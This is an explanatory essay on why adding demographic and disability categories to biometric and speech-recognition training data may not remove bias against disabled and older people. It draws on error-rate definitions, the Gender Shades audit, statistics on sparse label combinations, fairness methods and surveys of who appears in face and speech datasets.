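# Why adding categories to biometric training data does not remove bias against disabled and older people

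## What recognition systems learn from, and the claim that more categories will not fix them

Biometric systems are computer programs that use measurements of a person's body or behaviour, such as their face, voice or walk. People encounter them when they unlock a phone, pass through an airport or ring a bank that checks callers by voice. Speech recognition, which turns speech into text, learns from the same kind of data and has many of the same problems. All these systems learn from examples, and they fail more often for disabled people and older people, who are scarce in those examples.

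The usual remedy for bias in training data is to add the missing groups. This worked fairly well for skin colour and gender, but since 2019 a number of disability researchers have doubted that it will work for disability. They argue that impairments differ from person to person, change over years or within a day, and often occur together, so a dataset with more categories would still miss many of the people its makers meant to include.

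### How a system learns, and how it turns the right person away

The supplier of a bank's voice check, for example, starts with training data consisting of recordings of several thousand speakers, each labelled with the speaker's identity. Software converts every recording into a list of numbers, and training adjusts the software repeatedly until two recordings of the same speaker give similar lists and recordings of different speakers give dissimilar ones. Nobody specifies what makes a voice distinctive, so the software compares voices using whatever differences separated the speakers in the training data. A manner of speaking that hardly any of them had has very little effect on the comparison. The supplier then tests the software on speakers it kept out of the training data.

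In use, the customer first records a voice sample. On each later call, the software scores how similar the new recording is to the sample, and the bank accepts any caller who scores above a threshold. Suppose the scores run from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.70. A customer's calls usually score about 0.85. Then a stroke slurs her speech, and her next call scores 0.58. The bank refuses her even though she is the real customer, an error called a false rejection. The bank could lower the threshold to 0.55 to let her in, but it would then admit more impostors to everyone's accounts.

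Engineers measure this kind of failure with the false non-match rate. As the trade publication Biometric Update explains it, the rate at a threshold T comes from all the genuine comparisons, N of them, in which both samples belong to one person:

false non-match rate at T = (genuine comparisons that score below T) ÷ N

The opposite error is a false match, which links two different people. The *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), a comparison of face algorithms by the US standards institute NIST, shows that as the threshold rises, the false match rate falls towards zero and the false non-match rate rises towards one. These rates also pool everyone's results. If the customer makes five of the bank's ten thousand calls and all five fail, they add 0.05 percentage points to the bank's error rate, and the bank may never notice.

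Including people like her in the training data does not guarantee that a system will recognise them either. Guo, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities*, warn that current techniques may still pass over disabled people as outliers, meaning examples that differ greatly from most of the data.

### Three tasks that are easy to confuse

Identification determines who a person is. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice of Request for Information (RFI) on Public and Private Sector Uses* (2021) uses the word more narrowly, for picking out one person, or everyone, in a crowd, and calls checking a claimed identity, as the bank does, verification. Both tasks concern identity, and false rejection is an error in this category.

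Transcription involves working out what a person said, not who they are. Its accuracy is usually measured by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "please turn on the light in the kitchen" and the software writes "please turn on light in the chicken", one of the eight words is missing and another is wrong, so the error rate is 25 per cent.

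A more basic task is locating points, such as facial landmarks like the corners of the mouth, or the joints of a moving body. Researchers measure how far each point marked by the software is from where a human annotator put it. Many face systems locate these points first and use them to straighten or crop the picture, so marking the mouth in the wrong place can cause errors in later steps.

A physical difference that causes errors in one of these tasks may cause none in another. A system may find it very hard to transcribe a man whose speech is slurred in the same way every day, but quite easy to tell him apart from other callers. If a woman's movements change with each dose of medication, the sample she gave in the morning may not match her in the afternoon. Guo and colleagues expect gesture systems to perform differently within and across days as medicines take effect and wear off. Extra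 data that fixes one of these failures therefore may not fix the others.

Face software also performs tasks beyond these three. Guo and colleagues list detection, which means checking whether a picture contains a face, and analysis, which means guessing attributes such as gender or emotion. The best-known case of added data improving results comes from analysis.

### Impairment and disability

An impairment is a difference in how a person's body or mind works, such as slurred speech or a missing limb. Disability is the exclusion that results when surroundings and systems do not fit a person with an impairment. Guo and colleagues use the words this way, following what disability scholars call the social model. The older medical model treats disability as an individual's illness or disorder. *Disability, Bias, and AI* (Whittaker, Alper and colleagues, 2019), a report published by New York University's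 AI Now Institute after a workshop of disability scholars and AI developers, describes both models. It also warns that the social model, if held too strictly, plays down the difficulty of living with something like chronic pain.

For the bank's customer, the slurring is the impairment and the locked account is the disability. If the bank let her use a passcode or speak to a member of staff, she could reach her money even though her speech was still slurred. A recording can capture her slurring but not whether the bank will lock her out, so a dataset's "disabled" label usually stands for a diagnosis or a visible sign. Even a perfectly balanced dataset would not help a wheelchair user if the face scanner is mounted too high.

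### The remedy and its best-known success

Hardly anyone disputes that people who are missing from the training data will be missing from the model. Whittaker and colleagues themselves accept this, noting that a car's pedestrian detector trained on no images of wheelchairs will probably fail to recognize wheelchair users as pedestrians. The dispute is over whether adding the missing data is enough.

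The main evidence that it can be comes from Gender Shades, an audit by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. Buolamwini assembled more than 1,200 photographs in which women and darker-skinned people were much better represented than usual, had a dermatologic surgeon grade each face on a six-point scale of skin tone, and ran three companies' software on them to measure how often it got the person's gender wrong. According to the World Economic Forum's *AI facial recognition works better for white skin* (2018), the error rate was never above 0.8 per cent for light-skinned men, but it was 20.8, 34.5 and 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women. Ordinary tests had hidden this. One company's researchers had claimed more than 97 per cent accuracy for a face recognition system on a test set that was more than 77 per cent male and more than 83 per cent white.

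The companies then updated their products. Citing an IBM blog post, Park, Bernstein and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Representation and Representativeness of Age in AI Data Sets*, report that developers used a more balanced training set and cut the error nearly ten-fold on a test similar to the original. In an independent repeat of the audit in August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini found that IBM's error for darker-skinned women was 16.97 per cent, about half of what it had been (*Actionable Auditing, Revisited*, 2022). IBM had announced 3.46 per cent because it counted only the answers its software gave with at least 99 per cent confidence.

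At the other two companies, the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups shrank about ten-fold between May 2017 and August 2018, from 20.8 to 1.52 percentage points at Microsoft and from 33.7 to 3.6 at the Chinese firm Face++. But Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, still misclassified 31.37 and 22.5 per cent of darker-skinned women.

Nobody outside IBM and Microsoft has been able to determine how much of the improvement came from the new data, because both companies also changed their models. IBM's Ruchir Puri told the World Economic Forum that the new model used half a million balanced images and a different underlying neural network. Microsoft, which announced that it had cut errors by up to 20 times for people with darker skin, described both new training data and an improved classifier.

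There are also reasons to doubt that the result carries over to disability. The audit tested a classification with two possible answers and sorted people by gender and by lighter or darker skin, which makes four groups that are easy to fill. A person seldom changes group from one photograph to the next. Raji and Buolamwini also excluded every face that the software failed to detect. This was sensible for measuring gender errors, but it would make a system look better than it is if its main fault was failing to detect certain faces. Better gender classification also did not mean better identification. They cite NIST tests of 189 algorithms, in which false matches in verification were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African-American faces as for Caucasian ones, depending on the algorithm.

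### The case against more categories

Whittaker and colleagues argue that expanding a dataset with new categories to account for disability "won't work" as a way of getting disabled people represented. Disability covers a vast number of physical and mental conditions. Many are rare, many are invisible, and they can come and go over a lifetime or within a single day. Datasets sort people into fixed categories, and adding more categories doesn't change that. Whittaker and colleagues add that collecting the extra information may mean more surveillance of the people it is supposed to help.

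The broader claim, which covers data of any kind, is that "No amount of 'additional data' can solve this problem." They argue that a system trained on examples learns the majority's patterns as the norm, so more examples strengthen that norm and push unusual people further outside it. Their evidence is a story about Jutta Treviranus, a disability scholar, who showed models meant to guide self-driving cars some footage of a friend who often propels her wheelchair backwards. All of the models would have run her over. The developers explained that the models were immature and could not yet recognise people in wheelchairs. When Treviranus later tested the improved versions, they would still have run her friend over, and with greater confidence.

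The story is weak support for so sweeping a claim. Treviranus could only presume that the models had learned from the average wheelchair that wheelchairs travel forwards. If so, more examples of the common case made the models worse at the rare one, which is a serious warning about careless data collection. But the story includes no trial with footage of people who push themselves backwards, the data that a defender of adding categories would ask for.

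The later statement, *Areas of Strategic Visibility* (2021), goes less far. Mankoff, Kasnitz and colleagues wrote it as researchers in disability studies, accessibility and computing. It is dated January 2021, but the year is almost certainly a mistake. The statement responds to a request for information that the Office of Science and Technology Policy issued on 8 October 2021, with comments open until 15 January 2022, and it cites a source retrieved in December 2021. A date of January 2022 fits this evidence, and the statement went online later that year.

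Mankoff and colleagues argue that addressing bias is "not a simple task of increasing the number of categories represented", because impairment is neither static nor uniform. One person may have several impairments that affect each other, and an accent or unfamiliarity with technology can add complications. The same impairment also varies between people, with age of onset and over time. The researchers point out that software which discards outliers, or reduces their influence, is more likely to discard disabled people's data because those data are so varied. CREATE, the accessibility research centre at the University of Washington that led the response, notes that someone who has no fingerprint, or who walks or speaks differently than a system is built to recognise, cannot get the service.

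Mankoff and colleagues also describe how software can accept the wrong person. When few people in the data share a rare impairment, the software may learn to recognise the impairment instead of the individual, and then let one person into another's account. At the bank, the software might fail to match the customer's slurred voice to her own earlier sample but match it to a stranger's.

Yet in the same passage, Mankoff and colleagues call it critical to collect data from people in many contexts, with multiple impairments and over multiple timescales. That is hard to reconcile with the view that no amount of additional data can help. Yet they cite Whittaker and colleagues for the point about categories, so the two documents are not independent evidence for it. Neither reports an experiment, and Guo and colleagues, whom Mankoff and colleagues cite for many of their examples, present their own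 list of likely failures as hypotheses to test. The camps are also not sharply divided, since Meredith Ringel Morris of Microsoft Research co-wrote the AI Now report, the paper by Guo and colleagues, and the one by Park and colleagues, who hold that more balanced data can often reduce such disparities.

### Adding people and adding labels

Much of the disagreement is about what "adding" means. A developer can add recordings or pictures of people whose bodies, voices and movements differ, or add labelled categories such as a diagnosis, a severity grade or an age band. Developers often do both, but neither requires the other. A company could make its set of speakers far more varied by recording three hundred people with unclear speech, without noting anyone's diagnosis or adding any other category. It could also pay workers to sort its existing photographs into age bands, which would add categories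 but no new people.

Adding people to the training data changes what the software learns, while adding labels mostly lets the developer count errors group by group and balance the data between groups. This is important, since Buolamwini and Gebru could not have found their gap without labels for skin tone. But a label does not record the differences among the people it covers. "Moderate Parkinson's" covers a woman whose voice has faded to a whisper and a man who speaks loudly but too fast, both before and after their morning medication. A developer who collects a hundred recordings under that label cannot be sure they include both kinds of voice. Adding more labels to separate them soon leaves too few people under each.

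The narrow claim by Whittaker and colleagues, like the sentence from Mankoff and colleagues, is an objection to relying on labelled categories. Only the broader claim, that no amount of data will be enough, is an objection to adding more varied people to the data. An experiment in which extra speakers or faces reduce errors is therefore evidence against the broader claim but not the narrow one. To test the narrow claim, a researcher would have to train a system twice on the same people, balancing them by label only one of those times, and see whether the labels made any difference for the people they describe badly.

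## The statistical argument: more combinations than people

The disability researchers who doubted the value of more categories gave no numbers, but a statistical argument supports their case. Each label a developer adds splits people into smaller groups, until there are more groups than people in the training data. Whether this makes a recognition system fail depends on how people within a group differ and how much the system can learn about one group from another.

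### How the cells multiply

Suppose a developer is planning a speech dataset for people whose speech is hard to understand. She labels each speaker with one of five conditions: Parkinson's disease, Down syndrome, cerebral palsy, stroke, or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively weakens the muscles. She adds one of four grades of severity, one of four age bands and one of six accents. A cell is one combination of these labels, such as severe Parkinson's speech in a person over 75 with a Spanish accent. The number of cells is the product of the options:

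5 × 4 × 4 × 6 = 480

This assumes that nobody has two of the conditions, but a person with Down syndrome can also have a stroke. Five conditions make ten pairs, so allowing one or two conditions gives 15 options instead of five, and 1,440 cells. Allowing any combination of one to five conditions gives 31 options and 2,976 cells. Even this count includes only one severity grade for each person's speech as a whole.

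The five conditions are those covered by the Speech Accessibility Project, a large collection of English speech run by the University of Illinois. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used recordings of 524 of the project's speakers. The table compares that number with the number of cells. Its last column gives the share of cells that would be empty if speakers were assigned to them at random, with every cell equally likely.

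| Conditions allowed per speaker | Cells | Speakers per cell | Cells with nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 480 | 1.1 | 34% |
| One or two | 1,440 | 0.36 | 69% |
| Any mix of the five | 2,976 | 0.18 | 84% |

Real speakers are spread less evenly than this, and people with Parkinson's supplied nearly three-quarters of the training speech. Zheng and colleagues also set aside 155 speakers for development and testing, which left 369 for training. At least 111 of the 480 cells therefore had no speakers in the training data, even if no two speakers shared a cell.

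Larger collections have not closed the gap. Muller, Roberts and colleagues (2026) combined 61 speech collections in *CANDOR* and counted 2,057 speakers with dysarthria, which is speech made unclear by weak or poorly controlled muscles. That is still fewer than 2,976. When they sorted the speakers by language and condition alone, only 33 of the 90 combinations contained anyone.

Counting cells exaggerates the problem in one respect, because some cells contain few people in the population as well as in the data. Few people develop Parkinson's before 40, so a system that handles their speech badly fails few people. If 70 per cent of the 524 speakers belonged to the 100 most common cells, those cells would have between three and four speakers each. The other 157 speakers would be spread over the remaining 380 cells. The shortage would be worst in those cells, which contain the people in what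 Guo and colleagues call the "long tail" of disability.

### Impairments that occur together

The larger counts matter only if combinations are common, and official figures suggest that they are. According to Statistics Canada, 71 per cent of Canadians with a disability had more than one type in 2022, with 37 per cent having two or three and 34 per cent having four or more. The survey covers ten named types, including pain, mobility, hearing, memory and mental health, which can occur alone or together in 1,023 ways.

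Combinations of disabilities become more common with age. *A demographic, employment and income profile of persons with disabilities* (Hébert, Kevins and colleagues, 2024) gives the rate of each type of disability by age group. The sum of the rates for the ten types, divided by the share of people with any disability, gives an average of 2.4 types per disabled person at ages 15 to 24 and about 3.3 from age 65. The US Census Bureau asks different questions and finds a similar pattern. In Minnesota in 2024, 28 per cent of people aged 65 and over had a disability and 14 per cent had more than one type, according to Minnesota Compass. Among adults under 65, the shares were 10 and 4 per cent.

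These figures probably overstate how often impairments combine in a recording. The disability types in the Canadian survey describe limits on daily life, so one woman's arthritis could count as pain, flexibility and mobility without changing her voice or face. On the other hand, the survey leaves out people who live in institutions. Neither survey measures how many people have two impairments that both affect the voice, or both affect the walk, which is the figure a developer would need.

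### People who share every label

Even if the developer collected data for every combination of categories, the people within each one would differ. In *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (2018), Trewin, an accessibility researcher at IBM, describes this variation as the main difference between disability and attributes such as gender. Trewin adds that people differ widely even within groups that look uniform, such as autistic people.

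Results from the speech competition give this some support. The winning system's average word error rate was 9.6 per cent for speakers with Parkinson's, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points between speakers, and 5.1 per cent for speakers with ALS, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points. Because an error rate cannot fall below zero, a standard deviation larger than the average means that the system did well for most speakers with Parkinson's and very badly for a few. A Parkinson's diagnosis is therefore a poor guide to whether the system will understand a customer.

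But a diagnosis is a much broader group than a cell, because these figures do not separate speakers by severity, age or accent. Finer labels would presumably account for part of the spread. If they accounted for half of the variance (the square of the standard deviation), a spread of about 10 points would remain, as large as the average error. If they accounted for nine-tenths, only about 4 points would remain, and the case against categories would be much weaker. Finding out which figure is closer would require measuring the spread within cells.

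### How outliers disappear

Trewin's second argument is that even when unusual people are in the data, developers often treat examples that fit no common pattern as noise and disregard them. This can happen before training starts. In *Considerations for AI Fairness for People with Disabilities*, which grew out of a workshop of 40 advocates, researchers and practitioners, Trewin, Basson and colleagues (2019) warn that data cleaning may remove people whose data the developer has mistaken for measurement errors.

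Suppose the speakers in a dataset average 150 words a minute with a standard deviation of 20, and the developer discards any recording more than three standard deviations from the average, meaning any slower than 90 words a minute or faster than 210. This removes some faulty files, but also the recordings of a man whose stroke has slowed his speech to 70 words a minute and a woman whose Parkinson's has sped hers up to 220. Even if the developer recruited these two because their speech was unusual, the rule discards their recordings. Merging datasets can have the same effect. Trewin and colleagues give the example of combining photographs with fingerprints, which may exclude people who have no fingers because they have no fingerprint record.

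Training can still fail people with unusual speech whose recordings remain after cleaning, because it selects the version of the software with the lowest average error over all the recordings. Suppose there are 10,000 recordings, 50 of them from people with unusual speech. Version A gets 5 per cent of words wrong for typical speakers and 60 per cent for the others. Version B gets 5.3 per cent wrong for typical speakers and 20 per cent for the others. Over all the recordings, A's error is 5.28 per cent and B's is 5.37 per cent. Training therefore selects A, although B is far better for the 50 recordings and hardly worse for the rest.

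With 75 unusual recordings instead of 50, B would have the lower average. So a developer can overcome this obstacle by adding people, without labelling anyone. This counts against the broader claim by Whittaker and colleagues that no amount of additional data can solve the problem. Adding people would not work if each of the 75 spoke in a completely different way, because no single version of the software would then be better for all of them. Trewin points out that a model flexible enough to fit many rare patterns may overfit, meaning it fits quirks of the training examples that do not hold for new people. Developers therefore prefer simpler models, which may serve outliers poorly.

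Test scores can understate how badly software serves the same people. A word error rate can exceed 100 per cent because software sometimes adds words that nobody spoke. In their competition, Zheng and colleagues capped each recording's rate at 100 per cent so that a few extreme values would not distort the result. The cap is reasonable, since a transcript with three times as many errors as words is hardly less useful than one with as many errors as words. But it changes the scores of only the recordings that the software handled worst. The competition also gave longer recordings more weight, so people who could manage only short phrases counted for less.

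### What a small test can show

A developer could avoid all these traps and still not know whether the system works for a particular cell. Suppose the bank's voice check wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the people in some group, and the supplier tests it once on each of 20 members. The chance that all 20 get through is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent. Even if the false rejection rate were 14 per cent, all 20 would get through about one time in twenty. The supplier would need to test 59 people to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure at a rate of 5 per cent.

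Comparing two groups takes many more. Suppose the system rejects 5 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of another. Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference and accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The standard approximation for the number of people in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values that correspond to those two standards. With rates of 0.05 and 0.10, n comes to about 430. Testing 480 cells at that size would take some 206,000 people, and 2,976 cells would take almost 1.3 million.

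Recording the same people again does not solve this problem, because if the system rejects a person once, it is likely to reject them again. If 20 people make ten calls each and the correlation between the results of one person's calls is 0.5, the 200 calls carry about as much information as 36 calls from 36 different people.

Small groups can also look worse than they are. If 100 groups of 20 people all have the same true rejection rate of 5 per cent, about 36 of them will show no rejections, and one or two will show four or more, a rate of at least 20 per cent. The results would show large gaps between groups where none exist. Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, warns that estimates of gaps between groups can be especially biased for small groups, and that machine learning papers rarely give error bars.

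In practice, researchers leave small groups out. Zheng and colleagues reported separate results only for Parkinson's and ALS, because the 50 speakers in their final test included too few people with Down syndrome, cerebral palsy or stroke. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, but Wang notes that auditors may exclude any category that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. At most 50 categories can each reach 2 per cent, so under a similar rule an auditor could skip at least 430 cells in a dataset with 480.

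Larger differences in rejection rates take fewer people to detect. Detecting a rate of 30 per cent against 5 per cent takes only about 35 people per group. If the supplier already knows from a very large test that the rate for typical callers is 5 per cent, detecting a group with double that rate takes about 200 people rather than 430. A modest audit can therefore find the groups that a system serves very badly, but it is likely to miss moderate gaps in rare groups.

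### Why a system may not need every cell

The best reply to the cell argument is that a system does not learn each cell separately. If each label changes speech in the same way whatever the other labels are, describing all 480 cells takes 16 quantities: one baseline, four adjustments for the other conditions, three for the other severities, three for the other age bands and five for the other accents. If every pair of labels also has a joint effect, so that age matters more for some conditions than for others, the total rises to 99, still well below the 369 training speakers.

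Recognition software doesn't work with labels like these, but the same reasoning applies to the features it learns. Slow speech, a breathy voice and blurred consonants occur in several conditions, so a model trained on some speakers with each feature may cope with a person who has all three because of a condition missing from the training data. If so, a developer needs varied speakers but can do without examples of most combinations of categories. Speech experiments would need to test whether learning carries over between conditions in this way.

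Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022) tested the idea on other groups in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*. They studied intersectional groups, which are defined by two or more attributes at once, such as Black women. They used Californian census records to predict outcomes such as income. To see what a model could learn about Black women from other people, they trained it on one group at a time, with the same number of people each time, and tested it on Black women. A model that guesses would score 50, and a perfect one would score 100.

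The choice of training data made little difference to predicting income, with scores from 75 to 77. In the task of predicting who travels more than 20 minutes to work, a model trained on Black women scored 67, compared with 64 for one trained on Black men, 63 for white women and 59 for white men. The researchers then trained models on a mixture of Black men and white women, two groups that each share one attribute with Black women. In a third task, predicting public health coverage, this mixture did almost as well as training data that included Black women. In the travel task it did not, although the results were somewhat noisy. A small group's patterns could be learned from related groups in one task and apparently not in another, and there was no way to know which without testing.

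This result supports the reply but is only loosely relevant to voices and faces. Census records are tables with a few dozen columns, the study used four groups, and everyone in a group shared both attributes. Wang and colleagues mention disability as an identity whose members may have united over a shared hardship without sharing a particular trait. Software can learn from slurred speech or a tremor, but not from a history of exclusion. What it learns from one disabled person can therefore apply to another only if their impairments are similar, which the label "disabled" does not guarantee.

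In *Fairness of AI for People with Disabilities*, White compares the shortage of data from disabled speakers to the shortage for linguistic minorities. The comparison holds only in part, because speakers of a minority language share its sounds and words, so each new recording helps with all of them, while two people with unclear speech may have little in common. White also agrees with Trewin that the diversity of disabled people makes it risky to generalise from group membership, and wants learning methods that need less data.

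In a 2025 paper, Wang argues that fairness researchers have treated race, gender, age and disability as interchangeable, and that anyone who applies a method designed for one to another should have to justify it. Wang gives disability as an example of a category whose members may have more differences than similarities, which is a reason not to assume that a remedy that worked for skin tone will work for disability. But Wang also thinks that computer scientists worry too much about "exploding" numbers of groups, because researchers can tell from the context which attributes matter. A bank's voice check, for example, does not need a label for wheelchair use. Leaving out such labels would shorten a long list of attributes considerably, but it would do less to reduce the 480 cells above, since condition, severity, age and accent can all change a voice.

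### Fairness methods with and without labels

Wang and colleagues also tested whether finer labels make a system fairer. They trained six models, five of them designed for fairness, on the same records, but labelled people of Asian and Pacific Islander origin as one group, as two, or as more than ten, such as Hmong and Cambodian. Each time they measured the largest gap between any two of the finest groups. The finest labels did not always give the smallest gap. In the travel task the best result, a gap of 3 percentage points, came from a model trained with only two groups. They suggest that models may overfit when groups are small, or that some groups are alike enough to benefit from sharing a label.

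This is the closest to a direct test of the narrow claim about categories, although it uses census data. It suggests that adding categories to the training data can help or harm, depending on the task. For testing, however, Wang and colleagues recommend using the finest labels available, with error bars for small groups, and also reporting results for the larger groups.

When labels are available, the simplest method is to give some examples more weight. Doubling the weight of the 50 unusual recordings in the earlier example would make version B win, much as recording 50 more people would. But reweighting adds no new voices, so the software fits the same 50 recordings more closely and may memorise them. Wang and colleagues point out that two published methods for overlapping groups instead weight each group by its size, which gives less importance to the smallest.

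Another method changes the threshold but not the model. The bank could accept a score of 0.55 from customers it knows have slurred speech and keep 0.70 for the rest. This adds only one number per group, so it is less prone to overfitting, and Wang and colleagues expect finer labels to be more useful with this method. But the bank would have to know which customers to include. Trewin and colleagues caution that people may not want to identify as disabled, and that software that infers a disability raises serious ethical problems.

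Some methods don't use labels. The crudest, which researchers call fairness through unawareness, is to collect no information about disability. Trewin shows that this can fail because an impairment affects other data, such as the time a person takes to complete an online test. A voice check will still give a slurred voice a low score, even if it has no data on who has had a stroke.

A more ambitious approach, distributionally robust optimisation, trains the software to minimise its error on the recordings it handles worst, say the worst 2 per cent, rather than its average error over all recordings. In the example of 10,000 recordings, that would be 200 recordings, probably including those of most of the 50 unusual speakers, so training would favour version B. Nobody would have to disclose a diagnosis, and a person whom no category describes would count as much as anyone else.

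A method that concentrates on the recordings a model handles worst will also concentrate on files with the wrong transcript, a barking dog or a broken microphone. Outlier removal has the same difficulty in reverse. In both cases you can't tell from error alone whether a recording is faulty or the speaker is unusual, so somebody has to listen. Nor can a method that concentrates on hard examples protect a person whose kind of speech is missing from the training data. Success with other groups is also a poor guide. Wang cites a comparison of 19 methods for handling differences between training and test data, in which the results varied with both the dataset and the attribute.

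### Individual fairness

Trewin prefers to stop comparing groups, at least for decisions about people, and to use individual fairness instead. This idea, which Trewin takes from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, requires that similar people receive similar outcomes. Someone first has to define a measure of how similar two people are for the task. The difference between their outcomes must then be no larger than the distance between them on that measure.

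Trewin's example is a job with 1,000 applicants, 50 of them disabled, where software picks 20 for interview. Group fairness would require about one disabled applicant among the 20. The software could meet that requirement while excluding everyone who used a screen reader, and the employer would need to know who is disabled. Individual fairness requires that applicants with similar qualifications and test scores have similar chances. An auditor can check this by comparing pairs of applicants, without knowing whether either has a disability.

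The difficulty then lies in how similarity is measured. If the measure includes the time taken to finish the test, a blind applicant whose screen reader works badly with the website will look dissimilar to a sighted applicant with the same knowledge, and the unfair result will pass the fairness check. Every application needs its own measure, and Trewin acknowledges that bias can easily enter it.

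For voice and face recognition, Trewin asks only that software work equally well for different groups, and suggests gathering data from a broad set of them. But the individual approach also suits the bank, because all genuine account holders are alike in the one respect that matters, so each should have about the same chance of getting through. A supplier could test this by reporting, alongside the average, how many people the system rejects more than, say, a fifth of the time. That requires repeated recordings from each person but no diagnosis, severity grade or age band. Severe failures would show up quickly, since someone the system rejects half the time has about a one in a thousand chance of getting through ten calls in a row.

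The bank can't run this test on ordinary calls, because a rejected customer looks the same in its records as a rejected impostor. It needs volunteers whose identity it knows, and the result will cover only the kinds of people who volunteer. The test also doesn't show why some people are locked out, so someone would have to ask them to find out that, for example, most have had a stroke.

### Which premises need testing

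The cell counts and sample sizes are calculated from the chosen categories and error rates, so experiments will not change them. How much they matter for real systems depends on facts that cannot be calculated this way.

One is how much people in the same cell differ. If severity, age and accent explained most of the difference between speakers with the same diagnosis, a small set of labels would describe people well enough. To test this, a researcher would need each speaker's error rate and labels to calculate how much of the variation in error rates the labels explain. So far the evidence is only that speakers with Parkinson's differ enormously from one another.

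Another is whether impairments combine in ways that their separate effects do not predict. Researchers could test this by training a system on people who each have one impairment and trying it on people who have two. If it does about as well on them as a system trained on people with both, most of the 2,976 cells can stay empty with little loss of performance. If it does much worse, the number of combinations matters as much as the critics suppose.

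A third open question is how much developers' own practices contribute to the gap. Trewin describes a plausible way for disabled people to vanish from a dataset, but neither paper measures how often this happens. A developer could find out by logging every recording that the cleaning removed, having someone listen to a sample, and retraining the system with the genuine speakers restored. If that closes much of the gap, the remedy is a better cleaning rule, which requires neither new recordings nor new categories.

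## Who is in the datasets, and how they are labelled

The developer in the previous section knew every speaker's condition, severity, age and accent. Real datasets rarely come with that much information. Researchers who audit them by counting the people described in the documentation often cannot find out how old anyone is, and are even less likely to learn who has an impairment.

### Faces

Park and colleagues started from a list of 92 face datasets that another team had compiled from 277 papers published between 2014 and 2019. They read the documentation for all 92 and inspected the 31 they could still download on acceptable terms. Only 24 of the 92 gave any information about age. Five explicitly included people over 65, and only one, the Iranian Face Database, included anyone as old as 85. About five of its 616 people were over 80.

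In datasets whose documentation gave an age range, the oldest person was 56 on average. A quarter of the datasets with age information drew on undergraduates, who are easy for university researchers to photograph. In the United States, about 13 per cent of people were 65 or over in 2010.

The counts are minimums. The other 68 datasets may contain many older faces, especially if their makers took pictures from the web, but we can't tell from the documentation. The audit covered only datasets published by academics, and it counted ages, so we can't tell from it how many people had conditions such as facial paralysis.

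The age labels vary in quality. In 58 per cent of the 24 datasets, researchers photographed people in person and recorded the age each one gave. These datasets averaged 315 people. In 21 per cent, researchers subtracted a celebrity's date of birth from the date of the photograph. These averaged 169,000 people, mostly because one was very large. In 13 per cent, crowdworkers or students guessed ages from the pictures. A developer who wants a very large set of faces with known ages therefore ends up mainly with celebrities, who may not look much like other people their age.

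Guessing also adds errors that don't cancel out. Park and colleagues cite a study in which crowdworkers were more likely to label men's faces "young" and women's "old". An audit based on such labels would overcount older women and undercount older men.

*Fairness is in the details* (2025) describes a newer, less laborious way to test whether groups are equally represented in a face dataset. The method corrects automatic labels using 100 to 1,000 labels made by hand, then takes the majority result of three statistical tests. By design, it rarely flags balanced datasets, so it tends to pass somewhat unbalanced ones. It would also work poorly for rare groups. If one face in 200 had a visible difference such as a cleft lip, 1,000 hand-labelled pictures would include about five such faces.

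### Datasets collected from disabled and older people

Researchers have built some datasets specifically from recordings, pictures or movements of disabled or older people. *Data Representativeness in Accessibility Datasets* (Kamikubo, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reviews 190 of these, dating from 1984 to 2021. At least two people checked the documentation of each dataset. Ages were available for 89 datasets, of which 43 included at least one person aged 65 or over and six included someone aged 85 or over.

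Older people are therefore easier to find here than in the face datasets, where the comparable figure is five out of 24. But a dataset counts as including older people if it has a single 66-year-old, and most of the datasets are small. The 89 that give ages contain 6,050 people, an average of about 68 each. The datasets also hold very different kinds of data, including videos of Deaf signers, eye movements of autistic children and photographs taken by blind people, so the supplier of a bank's voice check could use only a few of them.

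Older people were concentrated in certain datasets. Of the datasets on cognitive impairment that reported ages, 84 per cent included someone aged 65 or over, partly because many concern dementia or Parkinson's disease. Datasets on autism, developmental disability and learning disability had few older people. Kamikubo and colleagues suggest that late diagnosis is one reason, since many older autistic people did not learn they were autistic for decades. So an autistic woman of 75 is likely to be missing both from general datasets and from the datasets meant to fill their gaps.

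The documentation was often poor. For 71 of the 190 datasets, the reviewers found nothing about age, gender, race or education. Only nine included race or ethnicity, and one of these had the number 1 beside each participant with no explanation. The documentation rarely showed whether participants had described themselves or a researcher had labelled them. The reviewers note that their list is incomplete and that they could not examine the data behind commercial products.

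### Speech

The two largest collections of impaired speech are Google's Project Euphonia and the University of Illinois's Speech Accessibility Project. Martin, MacDonald and colleagues (2025) report in *Project Euphonia* that the Euphonia collection had more than 1.5 million recordings from about 3,000 people by February 2025. Only Google's researchers can use these recordings, so everyone else depends on the breakdowns Google publishes.

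*Towards a Single ASR Model That Generalizes to Disordered Speech* (Tobin, Tomanek and Venugopalan, 2024) breaks down the 1,246 people whose recordings trained the model by gender, severity and condition, but not by age or accent. Speech therapists rated 12 per cent of them as having typical speech, 35 per cent as mildly impaired, 19 per cent as moderately impaired, 12 per cent as severely impaired and only 1.5 per cent (18 people) as profoundly impaired. Severity was unknown for a fifth of the speakers. Of those with a rating, 59 per cent had mild impairment or none. Nobody in the test set of 199 people was rated profound, so the test scores don't measure how well the model works for people with the least intelligible speech.

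The Speech Accessibility Project shares its recordings with organisations that sign an agreement. The mix of speakers has changed a great deal because the project recruited people one group of conditions at a time. At first it took only people with Parkinson's, which Zheng and colleagues say is why that group still supplied 73.4 per cent of the training hours in the April 2024 release, which had 524 speakers and about 415 hours of speech.

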